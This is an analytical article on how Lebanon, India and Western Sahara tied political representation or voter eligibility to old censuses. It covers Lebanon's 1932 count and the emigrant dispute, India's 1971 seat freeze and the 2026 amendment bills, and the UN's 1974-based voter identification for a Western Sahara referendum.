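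The largest dispute was over emigrants. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had left around the turn of the century, mostly for the Americas, as its silk industry declined. The census recorded 254,987 emigrants, 85% of them Christian. Christian leaders wanted to include the emigrants as full citizens, arguing that they had helped make the country richer. Muslim leaders replied that most of them paid no taxes in Lebanon.

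The Treaty of Lausanne made former Ottoman subjects nationals of the country where they lived on 30 August 1924, and gave emigrants two years to choose the nationality of their place of origin. The census therefore separated emigrants who had left before that date from those who left later, and taxpayers from everyone else.

The table uses Jaulin's figures to show what each choice would have meant. The last column divides the 55 seats of the 1943 parliament between Christians and Muslims in proportion to their numbers.

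| Who counts | Christians | Muslims and Druze | Christian share of everyone counted | Christian seats out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 396,946 | 386,469 | 50.0% | 27.9 |
| Residents and emigrants who left after 30 August 1924 | 452,281 | 398,649 | 52.5% | 29.2 |
| Residents and all tax-paying emigrants | 466,617 | 398,208 | 53.3% | 29.7 |
| Residents and all emigrants | 612,790 | 423,934 | 58.5% | 32.5 |

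Among residents, Christians outnumbered Muslims by only 10,477. The Christian total included 31,992 Armenians, some of them from families long settled in Lebanon. If officials had left out all the Armenians, Muslims would have led by 21,515. Officials also recorded 61,297 residents as foreigners, so reclassifying a fraction of them could have changed which group was larger.

Rania Maktabi, a professor at Østfold University College in Norway, examined these decisions in her 1999 study *The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited*. She concluded that Muslims had been the majority since modern Lebanon was created and that "there was no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance" (quoted in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*). The published count of residents doesn't show a Muslim majority, so her conclusion depends on rejecting some of the officials' decisions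 about who was Lebanese. But she is right that Christians had no clear majority unless the emigrants were counted.

Maktabi also argued that the census law let emigrants get around the rules for choosing Lebanese nationality. Jaulin disagrees, because the law listed emigrants who had chosen it in a separate register.

The government later gave the French authorities a population total of 875,252, 53.3% of it Christian, for use in dividing public posts. Its figures for Sunnis, Shia and Druze exactly match the sum of residents and tax-paying emigrants in Jaulin's own table. The government therefore seems to have counted emigrants according to whether they paid tax, as officials had done in the 1921 census. Jaulin instead takes the total as evidence that the government had excluded the emigrants who left before 30 August 1924.

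### How six to five became the rule

In 1943, as independence approached, the acting head of state, Ayoub Tabet, counted all emigrants who had chosen Lebanese nationality when he allocated seats in parliament. Emigrants got a second chance to choose it in 1937–38, after Eddé, by then president, obtained an agreement with Turkey. Tabet counted 159,573 emigrants, 88% of them Christian, and assigned 32 seats to Christians and 22 to Muslims. The previous parliament had 22 Christians and 20 Muslims.

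Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. Egypt's prime minister and the French general Georges Catroux then agreed on 29 Christian seats to 24 Muslim seats, which matched the two populations when those emigrants were not counted. Edward Spears, the British representative, finally suggested six Christians for every five Muslims, or 30 seats to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

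The ratio therefore came from a negotiation in which both sides used census figures. Later writers often make it sound more exact. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009) reports that the 1932 census found about 793,000 people and a Christian majority of six to five, but that total covers residents, who were split almost equally between the two groups.

That summer, the Maronite leader Béchara al-Khoury and the Sunni leader Riad al-Solh made an unwritten agreement known as the National Pact. By custom, Lebanon has a Maronite president, a Sunni prime minister and a Shia speaker of parliament.

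### Why nobody held the next census

Khoury became president and kept postponing the census that was supposed to follow. In 1946 Pierre Gemayel, leader of the Phalange, a Christian party, responded to a Sunni movement's calls for a census by insisting that it include emigrants. Each side could support a census in principle but reject the other's idea of whom to count.

Maronites in particular feared that a Muslim majority would end their privileges, according to Country Studies. The government published only rough estimates. One for 1956 put Christians at 54% and Muslims at 44%, but critics objected that it relied on figures from a welfare programme.

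India also allocates parliamentary seats by an old population count, but the law that requires this has an end date. Lebanon's leaders never held another census, so they faced no deadline to reconsider.

Civil war broke out in 1975 and lasted fifteen years. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end it, moved powers from the Maronite president to the Sunni prime minister and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament, now 64 each. Negotiators didn't need a census to set an equal split, because they weren't trying to match the population.

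### What estimates say now

Every recent estimate puts Christians well below half of Lebanese citizens. An-Nahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) cites research by the Beirut company Information International, which found that 30.6% of about 5.5 million Lebanese were Christian. About 1.3 million of them lived abroad, according to The Daily Star's *New data sheds light on population changes in Lebanon* (2019). Another company, Statistics Lebanon, found that 31.7% of 4.88 million Lebanese were Christian in 2022.

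L'Orient Today's *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population* compares estimates that range from 19.4% to about 35%. Rabih Haber, who runs Statistics Lebanon, rejected the lowest. The Monthly (2025), a magazine published by Information International, gives 36%. If seats followed population, Christians would have 25 of the 128 at 19.4% and 46 at 36%. They would lose seats under every estimate, but how many is very uncertain.

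Voter lists are a poor substitute for a census. They include dead people, omit some living voters and register others in several places. As *The Population of Lebanon* explains, families also stay on the civil register of the place they came from, so the register doesn't show who has moved to Beirut or São Paulo.

Even the 1932 census is hard to quote reliably. The Monthly reports in its text that Christians made up 65% of the population, but the totals in its table give 59%.

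### The 1994 naturalisation decree

Although a community with a fixed share keeps its seats whether it grows or shrinks, Lebanon's communities still had a reason to add people, partly because Taif had just shown that the shares could change. New voters could also affect who filled the existing seats, because each seat is reserved for a member of a particular community but people of every religion in the district vote for it. The political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, points out that under the constituency boundaries of 1992 and 1996 Muslim voters elected most Christian members.

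In June 1994, President Elias Hrawi, a Maronite, and Prime Minister Rafic Hariri, a Sunni, signed a decree granting citizenship to a large group of people at once. It listed 88,278 people. Hourani (2011), in *The 1994 Naturalisation Decree*, gives a total of 157,216 once their children are included, and cites a later count of 202,527 up to March 2006. The Monthly's *Suicide of Lebanon’s Sects* divides the largest figure by community:

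| Community | People naturalised | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni | 118,295 | 58.4% |
| Shia | 28,425 | 14.0% |
| Alawite | 7,954 | 3.9% |
| Druze | 4,337 | 2.1% |
| Greek Orthodox | 10,736 | 5.3% |
| Armenian Orthodox | 9,977 | 4.9% |
| Greek Catholic | 6,617 | 3.3% |
| Syriac Orthodox | 5,568 | 2.7% |
| Maronite | 2,725 | 1.3% |
| Other Christian | 7,893 | 3.9% |

The government had a good reason to naturalise some of these people. Hourani reports that 36% were stateless, including Kurds and Bedouins. Stateless Hub's *I cannot vote, I cannot travel* traces statelessness partly to gaps in the 1932 registration, which left families without a nationality to pass on. But 42% of the new citizens were Syrian nationals, and the decree set no standards for deciding who qualified.

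An official in the Future Movement, the mainly Sunni party that grew out of Hariri's political organisation, told Hourani in 2010 that the decree was entirely political. One anonymous official's claim is weak evidence of what the government intended, especially since a Maronite president signed the decree. Still, the lack of standards made it easy for politicians to favour their own supporters.

The direct effect on the national balance was small. If Statistics Lebanon's 2022 figures are right, removing all 202,527 people would raise the Christian share from 31.7% to 32.1%, ignoring any children born to them after 2006. The change could be larger in districts where the new citizens registered together.

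The Maronite League, which defends Maronite interests, challenged the decree in court in August 1994. It argued that the decree upset the religious balance and gave citizenship to people who weren't entitled to it, while emigrants' descendants did not receive it. It also objected that naturalising Palestinians violated their right to return home.

Lebanon's highest administrative court did not rule until 2003, when it sent the files back to the interior ministry, which was supposed to find people who had obtained citizenship improperly. Hourani reports speculation that no prime minister wanted to sign the withdrawals, because his fellow Sunnis had gained most from the decree.

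In October 2011 President Michel Suleiman withdrew citizenship from 176 people and from relatives who had acquired it through them. That was 0.2% of the people listed in the decree. Hourani notes that the withdrawals affected Syriac Orthodox Christians in the town of Zahle most, although a Christian organisation had brought the case. Legal Agenda describes the citizenship of tens of thousands of people as unstable after the decree and the long review.

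### Mothers, refugees and descendants abroad

Since 1925, Lebanese nationality has normally passed through the father. A woman with a foreign husband can't pass hers on to their children, even if the children are born in Lebanon. But under a law passed in November 2015, a Brazilian could apply for citizenship if his father's father appeared in the 1932 emigrant register.

Kawalla (2022) notes that most of the descendants who benefit from such laws are Christian, and that foreign residents of Lebanon have no regular route to citizenship. *Citizenship, Migration, and Confessional Democracy in Lebanon* argues that sharing power by religion blocks reform and encourages arbitrary grants of citizenship instead. The argument is persuasive because any general rule would help some communities more than others, while politicians can bargain over a list of names. President Michel Aoun later signed another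 disputed list, of around 300 people. A minister told Asharq Al-Awsat that the largest batch of names came from the Maronite Foundation in the World.

The 2015 law could have had a much larger effect than the 1994 decree. The Monthly cites unverified figures of more than three million eligible people, of whom 250,000 to 300,000 might want citizenship. If 300,000 had become citizens and 90% of them were Christian, the Christian share would have risen from 31.7% to about 35%.

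By the time the law expired in November 2025, only about 1,100 people had regained citizenship. The Monthly had details for 943 of them, of whom 847 were Christian. Applicants had to find old civil records and could wait fourteen months for a decision. Church campaigns persuaded few people to do this for a country their grandparents had left. A government can offer membership to many people at once, as Hungary did, but those people also have to want it.

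Hundreds of thousands of refugees, by contrast, live in Lebanon but can't expect citizenship. About 175,000 Palestinians there were registered with the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2014, and most are Sunni. In 1965 Arab states agreed to let Palestinians work, travel and live in host countries, but allowed those countries to withhold nationality. Lebanon says its restrictions protect the refugees' right to return, but they also prevent a large increase in the number of Sunni citizens.

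The number of Syrians registered as refugees in Lebanon passed a million in April 2014. Naturalising them would have changed the balance far more than the 1994 decree did.

Lebanon froze the communities' shares but let governments keep adding and excluding citizens, whereas New Caledonia froze the list of people who could vote on independence.

### Whether silence kept the peace

Haber told The Nation that the present division is a compromise that makes Christians and Muslims accept one another. He claimed his company has counted every Lebanese citizen, village by village, but refused to share the data. Other defenders of the system point out that Syria's civil war did not set off a similar war in Lebanon.

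Maktabi calls the result "exclusionary stability" and thinks people exaggerate the danger of a census. A related criticism, published in Jadaliyya, is that the Taif Agreement entrenched the division between Lebanon's communities, whatever their numbers, by declaring the country the final homeland of all of them.

Nigeria gives the defenders some support, since almost every census there started a new fight. But Lebanon had gone 43 years without a census when its civil war began, so avoiding one didn't guarantee peace. The war had other causes, and nobody can show that a count in 1960 would have prevented it. The freeze left Muslims without an agreed way to revise the six-to-five ratio, which changed only after fifteen years of fighting. A census alone wouldn't have fixed this, because politicians would still have had to agree to act on it.

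Taif also promised an eventual end to the sharing of power by religion, under Article 95 of the constitution. Libnanews' *The Lebanese Constitution Turns 100* (2026) reports that the promise was still unfulfilled at the constitution's centenary in May 2026. The argument over emigrants also continues. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) of the dispute over voting from abroad found that the Lebanese state still treats a citizen as someone who is physically present.

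In September 2026, Libnanews' *Liban : les Libanais vers une minorité démographique* reported a study which found that about 54% of the people living in Lebanon were Lebanese. Organisers of a new census would have to decide whether to count the rest. If 31.7% of the Lebanese residents were Christian and none of the foreigners were, Christians would make up 17% of everyone in the country. If the count excluded foreign residents but added three million descendants of emigrants living abroad, 85% of them Christian like the emigrants of 1932, Christians would make up 52% of those counted.

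## India: seats frozen at the 1971 population, and calls for more children

Unlike Lebanon, India set an end date when it froze its division of seats, so politicians could prepare for a new count.

India's constitution gives each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to its population, and requires a new division after every census. This process, called delimitation, also includes redrawing constituency boundaries within each state. According to Patel's *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different* (2026), delimitation followed the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971, while the house grew from 494 seats to 543.

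By the 1970s the national government was also asking states to lower their birth rates. A state that succeeded would have fewer people at the next census than it otherwise would, and so might lose seats. To remove this penalty, parliament in 1976 passed the 42nd Amendment, which froze each state's share of seats at its 1971 level until after the 2001 census. The amendment passed during the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended democracy. The next government repealed much of it but left the freeze in place.

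While it lasted, the freeze also kept states from gaining seats by raising their birth rates or reporting residents who did not exist.

### An end date tied to a census

Parliament extended the freeze in 2001–02, before seats could be redivided. The 84th Amendment keeps the 1971 shares until the first census taken after 2026 is published. Its statement of reasons called the freeze a "motivational measure" to help states stabilise their populations.

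There is little sign that the freeze motivated anyone. *Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026) reports that the population of Bihar, in the north, has grown by about 215% since 1971, and that of Kerala, in the south, by 70%. The freeze gave neither state a reason to want more people, yet their birth rates diverged widely. Seats in parliament probably have little influence on how many children people have.

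Tying the end of the freeze to a census also made the date hard to predict. India normally holds a census every ten years, so Vaishnav and Hintson (2019), in *India's Emerging Crisis of Representation*, expected the relevant one in 2031. But India didn't hold the census due in 2021, and the one now under way records the population as of 1 March 2027 (Surya and Sriram, 2026, *Issues for Consideration*). A state preparing for 2031 would have learned in June 2025, when the government announced the schedule, that it had four years less than it thought.

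### How many people share a member

In 2011, the year of the last completed census, Kerala had 1.67 million people per Lok Sabha seat and Bihar had 2.60 million. A resident of Bihar therefore had about 64% as much representation as a resident of Kerala.

Researchers use the Webster method to work out how a fresh division would allocate seats. They choose a number of people per seat, divide each state's population by it and round to the nearest whole number. If the total doesn't match the size of the house, they adjust the number of people per seat and try again. For the 2011 census and a house of 543, about 2.27 million people per seat works. Uttar Pradesh, with 199.8 million people, would get 88 seats. Kerala, with 33.4 million, would get 15, rounded up from 14.7.

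The table combines census figures from Surya and Sriram with the gains and losses that Tillin and colleagues calculated. Andhra Pradesh and Telangana appear together because they were one state in 2011.

| State | Seats now | People per seat, 2011 (millions) | Change using the 2011 census | Change using 2026 projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 2.50 | +8 | +11 |
| Bihar | 40 | 2.60 | +6 | +9 |
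| Rajasthan | 25 | 2.74 | +5 | +6 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 29 | 2.50 | +3 | +4 |
| Gujarat | 26 | 2.32 | +1 | +2 |
| Haryana | 10 | 2.54 | +1 | +2 |
| Maharashtra | 48 | 2.34 | +1 | 0 |
| Karnataka | 28 | 2.18 | −1 | −2 |
| Odisha | 21 | 2.00 | −3 | −3 |
| West Bengal | 42 | 2.17 | −2 | −4 |
| Kerala | 20 | 1.67 | −5 | −6 |
| Andhra Pradesh and Telangana | 42 | 2.01 | −5 | −8 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 1.85 | −7 | −10 |

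Reallocation by population would move 19 seats between states using 2001 figures, 26 using the 2011 census and 36 using the 2026 projections, so each postponement has made the eventual correction harder.

Vaishnav and Hintson had reached similar results seven years earlier. Using the 2011 census, they found that Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh would gain a combined 22 seats, while Andhra Pradesh, Telangana, Kerala and Tamil Nadu would lose 17. They projected that by 2026 Bihar and Uttar Pradesh alone would gain 21 seats, and Kerala and Tamil Nadu would lose as many as 16.

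The two studies disagree much more about how large the house would have to be for every state to keep at least its present number of seats. Vaishnav and Hintson's figure was 848 seats, and the newer study's is 775. Most of the difference comes from Kerala's projected population, which is about 32.5 million in the older study and 36.2 million in the newer one. Kerala keeps its twentieth seat only if its population is at least 19.5 times the number of people per seat. That allows up to 1.67 million people per seat under the older projection and 1.86 million under the newer one. With fewer people per seat, every other state gets more seats, so the house has to be larger.

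### Equal votes or a kept promise

The northern states argue that every citizen should have an equal say, which is the constitution's ordinary rule. Someone born in Bihar in 1990 had no part in the state's family-planning record, but shares a member of parliament with far more people than someone born in Kerala that year. The underrepresented states are also among the poorest. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan made this point in an April 2026 article with a headline about India's delimitation battles "costing its poorest voters". The article is listed in the notes to a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

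The gap is smaller if one counts only people who vote. In 2011, 42.7% of people in Uttar Pradesh were under eighteen, compared with 28.6% in Tamil Nadu, and adults in Uttar Pradesh were less likely to vote. Vaishnav and Hintson found that slightly more people voted per constituency in Tamil Nadu than in Uttar Pradesh in 2014. But this doesn't answer the northern argument, because children need schools and clinics, and their member of parliament represents them too.

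The southern states reply that they followed national policy. Parliament assured them in 1976, and again in 2001–02, that they wouldn't lose seats for doing so during the freeze. If they now lose power to states that did less, governments will learn that cooperating with a national policy can permanently reduce their influence. Tamil Nadu's chief minister called the government's first plan of 2026 a "massive historic injustice".

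The south also pays a disproportionate share of the taxes that the national government redistributes to the north. Tillin and colleagues describe an informal balance in which the north receives more money and the south has more seats than its current population would give it. Reapportionment would take away the south's extra seats but leave the north's extra money. Smaller states couldn't rely on the upper house to protect them, because it also allocates seats largely by population, unlike the US Senate.

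Party interests make the dispute harder to settle. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) is strong in the north and weak in Tamil Nadu and Kerala. Vaishnav and Hintson calculated that if seats had been divided among the states according to the 2011 census, the BJP would have won 299 seats in the 2014 election instead of 282, assuming it won the same proportion of seats in each state.

The southern argument is a good reason to compensate the states that lowered their birth rates, but a weaker reason to do it with votes, since the votes of northern residents who broke no promise would then count for less. Money would be fairer, but a later parliament could take it away, and the southern states would have fewer votes to stop it. For this reason, Tillin and colleagues suggest combining a fiscal agreement with a stronger upper house and a formula that gives large states more seats than small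 ones, but fewer per person.

### Two chief ministers ask for babies

For three decades, Andhra Pradesh had barred people with more than two children from standing in local elections. South First (2024) reported that on 7 August 2024 the cabinet of its chief minister, Chandrababu Naidu, approved a bill to end the ban.

On 19 October Naidu went further and proposed incentives for larger families, according to The News Minute's *Why CMs Chandrababu Naidu and Stalin are talking about increasing the population*. He also promised a law that would reverse the old rule by barring people with too few children from standing in local elections. The News Minute reported that candidates would need more than two children, but Business Today's *'Have more children…'* (2024) put the minimum at two. A few days later M.K. Stalin, then chief minister of neighbouring Tamil Nadu, expressed similar views, according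 to the German broadcaster DW.

Andhra Pradesh's legislature repealed the two-child rule on 18 November without discussion, as South First reported in *CM Naidu's population push* (2024). The rule had penalised having a third child only for people who might stand for local office, so its repeal can't have added many births. South First later expected Naidu to go ahead with the two-child minimum as well.

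Naidu gave two reasons for wanting more children. He said the state needed "a young, productive workforce" and pointed to Japan, China and Germany, whose ageing populations have strained their economies. He also warned that slower population growth could cost the southern states seats in the Lok Sabha, which would be a disadvantage "in the long run", South First reported.

A government seeking seats at the next census would only need extra births before the reference date, while one worried about ageing would want births to rise steadily for decades, since a baby takes about twenty years to become a worker. Naidu's measures had no deadline, and he began before the government had announced the census date, so ageing looks like his main concern and seats an additional argument. Stalin had more reason to think about seats, because Tamil Nadu stood to lose more than any other state.

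Both men faced audiences reluctant to have more children. In a live poll at an event where Naidu spoke, 67% of respondents preferred not to have more than two children, and another 12% wanted only one.

### Whether the babies could arrive in time

The census counts newborns as well as adults. Couples who responded to Naidu's speech in October 2024 could have had babies from about July 2025, leaving about nineteen months for extra births before the census date of 1 March 2027. Couples who waited until the date was announced in June 2025 would have had about twelve months.

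This gave families time to have babies, but far too few to save many seats. Tamil Nadu would lose ten seats under the 2026 projections. The average constituency now has about 2.7 million people, so keeping all ten would take roughly 27 million more residents in a state that had 72 million in 2011.

If Tamil Nadu has 1.1 million births a year, or 15 for every 1,000 people counted in 2011, doubling them for nineteen months would add about 1.7 million people, enough for less than two-thirds of a seat. A 9% rise in births, the average Anderson found after countries introduced large cash benefits, would add about 157,000 people.

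States receive whole seats, so a small population increase helps a state only if it pushes the state past the point where its seat total rounds up. If Tamil Nadu is equally likely to be anywhere between two such points, 157,000 extra people give it about a 6% chance of gaining a seat.

Migration could raise a southern state's population faster than births could. Many people already move from the poorer north to the richer south, and each of them also lowers a northern state's total. A chief minister who cared only about the 2027 count would have done better to advertise southern jobs in Bihar than to ask newlyweds to have children. But even migration couldn't plausibly have added 27 million people in two years.

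### The bill that failed in April 2026

In April 2026, the government tried to settle the matter before the census could end the freeze. Its 131st Amendment Bill would have raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850. The government tied the expansion to a 2023 amendment that reserves a third of seats for women but takes effect only after a new census and delimitation.

Ministers promised that every state would keep its share of seats, but the bill didn't guarantee this. It returned to allocation by population, and an accompanying bill pointed to the 2011 census. Surya and Sriram calculated that in a house about 50% larger, Tamil Nadu would gain nine seats but its share would fall from 7.2% to 5.9%. Late in the debate the home minister, Amit Shah, offered to "return in an hour with an amendment" that would guarantee the shares.

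The bill won a majority, 298 votes to 230, but fell short of the 352 it needed because a constitutional amendment requires two-thirds of those voting. Vaishnav told The Wire that the mismatch between the text and the promises had been a major obstacle.

Another part of the bill carried a greater risk of manipulation. It would have let parliament decide by ordinary law when to reapportion seats and which census to use. A government usually has the simple majority needed to pass such a law, so it could have compared the results of several censuses and chosen the one that suited it. This could have shifted power without any increase in a group's population.

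### A freeze until 2051

On 30 November the government introduced a replacement, the 132nd Amendment Bill. It adds 50% to every state's seats and extends the freeze on their shares until 2051. The bill's official statement of purpose, quoted in Bar & Bench's *Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill* (2026), presents the expansion as a way to give "immediate effect" to the seats reserved for women.

Before the vote, Hindustan Times reported that the guarantee had won over southern parties (*Southern shift puts NDA closer to 'magic number' required for delimitation bill*, 2026). Stalin's party, the DMK, supported the bill. The Lok Sabha passed it by 363 votes to 166 on 1 December (Nair, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill passed with 363 votes*, 2026), and the upper house passed it by 177 to 65 on 3 December (The New Indian Express, *With Rajya Sabha nod, Parliament passes Delimitation Bill linked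 to women's reservation*, 2026).

The bill isn't yet law. Parliament sent it to the state legislatures on 4 December, and at least 14 of the 28 must ratify it before the president can sign it, according to the news agency IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026). The states have no deadline. If too few ratify it, the old rule still applies, and seats will be divided again by population after the 2027 census.

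The bill would barely change the five large southern states' share of seats, which would go from 23.8% (129 of 543) to 23.9% (195 of 816), according to the law minister's figures in IANS's *Delimitation seeks to maintain the current ratio of seats among states* (2026). These states had 20.7% of India's people in 2011. Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) objects that India has moved further from the principle of "one person, one vote, one value". By 2051, the seat shares will be based on a population count that is eighty years old.

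Officials will redraw constituency boundaries within each state using the latest published census. That will be the 2011 census unless the 2027 results come out first, and a district can no longer raise its 2011 count.

Ratification would leave the southern states with almost no reason to encourage births soon for the sake of seats. If Tamil Nadu raised its births by 9% for the 24 years from 2027 to 2051, it would add about 2.4 million people, enough for little more than one seat in the larger house. Even that gain would depend on parliament not postponing the new division a third time.

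## Western Sahara: a voter list tied to a past census

India's 1971 census determines how many seats each state has in parliament, but not who may vote. In Western Sahara, a desert territory on the Atlantic coast south of Morocco, the United Nations tried to use an old census to decide who could vote in a referendum. It hoped both sides in the war there would then trust the result.

Spain ruled Western Sahara until 1976. It handed control to Morocco and Mauritania under an agreement made in Madrid in 1975, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The Polisario Front, an independence movement, fought both countries. Mauritania gave up its claim in 1979, and Morocco has since controlled most of the territory. Human Rights Watch reports that more than 100,000 Sahrawis, the people of the territory, fled to camps in Algeria.

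In August 1988 Morocco and Polisario accepted a UN settlement plan in principle. Sahrawis would choose by vote between independence and joining Morocco.

### Why the UN chose 1974

The 1990 *Implementation plan proposed by the Secretary-General* gave a vote to every Western Saharan whom Spain had counted in its 1974 census and who was now at least 18, whether they still lived in the territory or had become refugees.

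The date was retroactive, because the 1974 census was fourteen years old when Morocco and Polisario accepted the plan. Neither side could add supporters to it. A count of residents in 1988 would have included Moroccans who had moved in since the takeover and left out the refugees in Algeria. The 1974 census avoided both problems, and neither side had carried it out.

The choice also suited the original timetable, which allowed only eighteen weeks after the ceasefire to finish the voter list. The UN scheduled the vote for January 1992, when anyone born after the census would still have been under 18. A complete census would therefore have included every adult Sahrawi who had been living in the territory in 1974.

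### Who had been left out

But the census was incomplete. Many Sahrawis were nomads, and some had left during Spanish rule. In April 1991 the Secretary-General therefore gave the UN's Identification Commission the job of removing the names of people who had died and considering applications from people who said they were Western Saharans omitted from the census.

The ceasefire began on 6 September 1991. That year Morocco moved large numbers of people into the territory, describing them as Sahrawis. If the UN had based the voter list on residence, moving there could have been enough to give them a vote. Under the 1974 rule, they still had to prove a long-standing connection to the territory.

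The main dispute became how close that connection had to be. In December 1991 the Secretary-General proposed wider criteria. The Moroccan news site Yabiladi lists four groups they covered besides people counted in the census: people who were in the territory in 1974 but missing from the census, their ancestors and descendants, children of parents born in the Sahara, and people who had lived in the territory. Residence counted only if it came before December 1974, so people who moved there in 1991 couldn't qualify through residence. But someone born in Morocco could qualify through a parent without ever having lived in Western Sahara.

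Morocco accepted the criteria immediately, although it found some of them too restrictive, according to the United Nations' *Question of Western Sahara* (1992). Polisario rejected them because they would expand the electorate too far beyond the people in the census. Later in 1992, Polisario agreed to discuss how to interpret the criteria, but it still objected to them. Both positions were reasonable, but each also suited the side that held it. Morocco wanted more voters from families living under its rule, while Polisario wanted to stay close to a list that predated that rule.

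### Interviews and tribal elders

The Identification Commission began interviewing applicants on 28 August 1994. Applicants had to come in person to one of its centres, such as those in the territory, the refugee camps and southern Morocco. The commission considered documents, but many families had few, so it also relied on sheikhs, tribal elders who could say whether they recognised an applicant's family. Each side appointed sheikhs and sent observers.

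After the interviews, the commission reviewed every file and could change the interviewer's decision, taking into account comments from the two sides and new information from applicants. It also compared its decisions about members of the same family, since a father's file might show whether his daughter qualified. In 1999 Morocco complained that this review had removed several thousand people.

Relying on elders gave both sides a way to delay the work. In 1999 the commission had to postpone interviews with a group of tribes, partly because Morocco hadn't appointed all its sheikhs for one of them, the Ait Ousa. Morocco also objected that Polisario's advisers to the sheikhs didn't belong to those tribes. The UN thought the rules allowed such advisers, but the dispute still delayed the interviews.

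MERIP's *UN Impasse in the Western Sahara* (1996) cites evidence that Morocco had intimidated tribal leaders in the territory, which raised doubts about whether the elders could speak freely. It also reports allegations by commission members that senior UN staff had pressed them to break established procedures. Outsiders couldn't easily check these claims, because the UN hadn't published the procedures and didn't plan to give rejected applicants a reason.

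### The disputed tribes

The worst deadlock was over tribes that the UN had placed in groupings H41, H61 and J51/52. They included northern tribes, many of whose members lived in Morocco, and tribes from the southern coast. According to a 1974 document seen by Yabiladi, Spain had counted 3,131 people from the northern tribes, out of 72,370. Polisario resisted mass applications from these groupings, while Morocco argued that their members were Sahrawis too.

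The Secretary-General suspended identification in May 1996. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led talks that produced a compromise in Houston the next year. The two sides agreed not to sponsor applicants from the disputed groupings, but they did not have to stop individuals from applying on their own.

The two sides disagreed again after the compromise. Polisario asked the commission to interview 603 people from these groupings who appeared in the 1974 census and were living near the camps or in Mauritania. Morocco had argued for admitting members of these tribes, but it refused to take part in these interviews, according to the United Nations (1999). This suggests that both sides cared about how applicants might vote as well as whether they qualified.

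In October 1998, Secretary-General Kofi Annan decided that the commission should interview anyone from the disputed groupings who came forward individually. He argued that shutting out whole groups could exclude people entitled to vote. The United Nations' *Question of Western Sahara* (1999) reports that Polisario formally accepted his proposals that year. Morocco raised concerns about them, and both sides accepted revised terms in spring 1999.

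### More appeals than voters

In July 1999 the commission published the first part of its list. It had accepted 84,251 (57%) of the 147,249 people it had identified up to September 1998. The second part, covering the disputed groupings, followed in January 2000.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People counted in the 1974 census | 72,370 |
| Identification files held in May 2000 | about 244,000 |
| Applicants interviewed by August 1999 | 155,923 |
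| Applicants accepted by February 2000 | 86,386 |
| Appeals filed by the end of February 2000 | about 134,000 |

The accepted list had more names than the 1974 census had counted, although many of the people counted must have died by 2000. At least 14,000 voters must have qualified in some other way, even if everyone in the census had survived and applied successfully. The wider criteria therefore enlarged the list, though by much less than Morocco wanted. In 1998 a Moroccan delegation had claimed that between 220,000 and 240,000 Sahrawis belonged on it.

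The total rose by only 2,135 after the commission dealt with the disputed groupings. Moroccan officials expressed "surprise and dismay" and questioned the commission's impartiality, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends MINURSO Mandate Until 31 May* (2000).

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation concerning Western Sahara* (2000) records 79,000 appeals against the first part of the voter list and 54,889 against the second. Of the appeals against the second part, 53,327 came from people who said the commission had wrongly excluded them. Just 22 people filed the other 1,562, which challenged people who had been accepted. About 75% of the appeals came from Morocco, 24% from the territory, and less than 1% from the refugee camps.

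These figures don't show how many applicants had invented a family connection. Some may have sincerely believed they qualified, or had a good claim but no elder willing to confirm it. The disputed tribes also lived mostly outside the camps, so few appeals would have come from there in any case. But much was still undecided. If everyone who appealed against exclusion had succeeded, the list could have grown to as many as 219,000 people, two and a half times its length at the time.

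Morocco insisted that every rejected applicant be allowed to appeal and bring witnesses with new information. Polisario wanted strict rules on which appeals the commission would hear, to avoid further delay. The commission had spent about 25 months interviewing applicants to identify the first 147,249 people, or nearly 6,000 a month. At that rate, hearing 134,000 appeals would have taken almost two years.

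### Why nobody voted

The dispute over the voter list caused much of the referendum's delay. The vote missed its January 1992 date because the two sides couldn't agree on who was eligible, and interviews didn't begin until more than two years later. In December 1999 the Security Council noted that the appeals left little chance of a vote before 2002, or even later (United Nations, 1999).

But the appeals process, though slow, could still have ended. New Caledonia later held votes on independence even though many people objected to its restricted roll. The further problem in Western Sahara was that neither side had shown it would accept an electorate that might make it lose.

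Nobody knows how the 86,386 accepted voters would have divided. Suppose all of them had voted and 60% had chosen independence. Independence would have won by about 17,300 votes. The result would have been a tie if the commission had admitted about 17,300 more people, all in favor of joining Morocco. That number equals about 13% of the number of appeals, so the handling of appeals could easily have decided the territory's future.

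Morocco's behaviour is the clearest evidence that it wouldn't risk defeat. In July 1999 its new king, Mohammed VI, spoke of a "confirmative" referendum, meaning one that would confirm Morocco's claim. After the second part of the list came out, Moroccan officials warned that the vote wouldn't take place if anyone from the Sahara lost the right to take part. The UN could hardly meet that condition while Morocco rejected the UN's judgment about who was from the Sahara.

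Polisario pressed for a quick vote in 2000, after the commission had produced a fairly short voter list. Polisario had been much less accommodating when the wider criteria seemed likely to add many more voters. Its willingness to vote on the 2000 list doesn't show that it would have accepted a longer one.

Both sides made real concessions. Morocco promised in writing in 1992 to respect the result, and Polisario accepted applications from individual members of tribes it had fought to keep out. These concessions let the commission finish its interviews, but in February 2000 the Secretary-General complained that each technical solution led to a new difficulty. This suggests that the two sides disagreed about more than technicalities.

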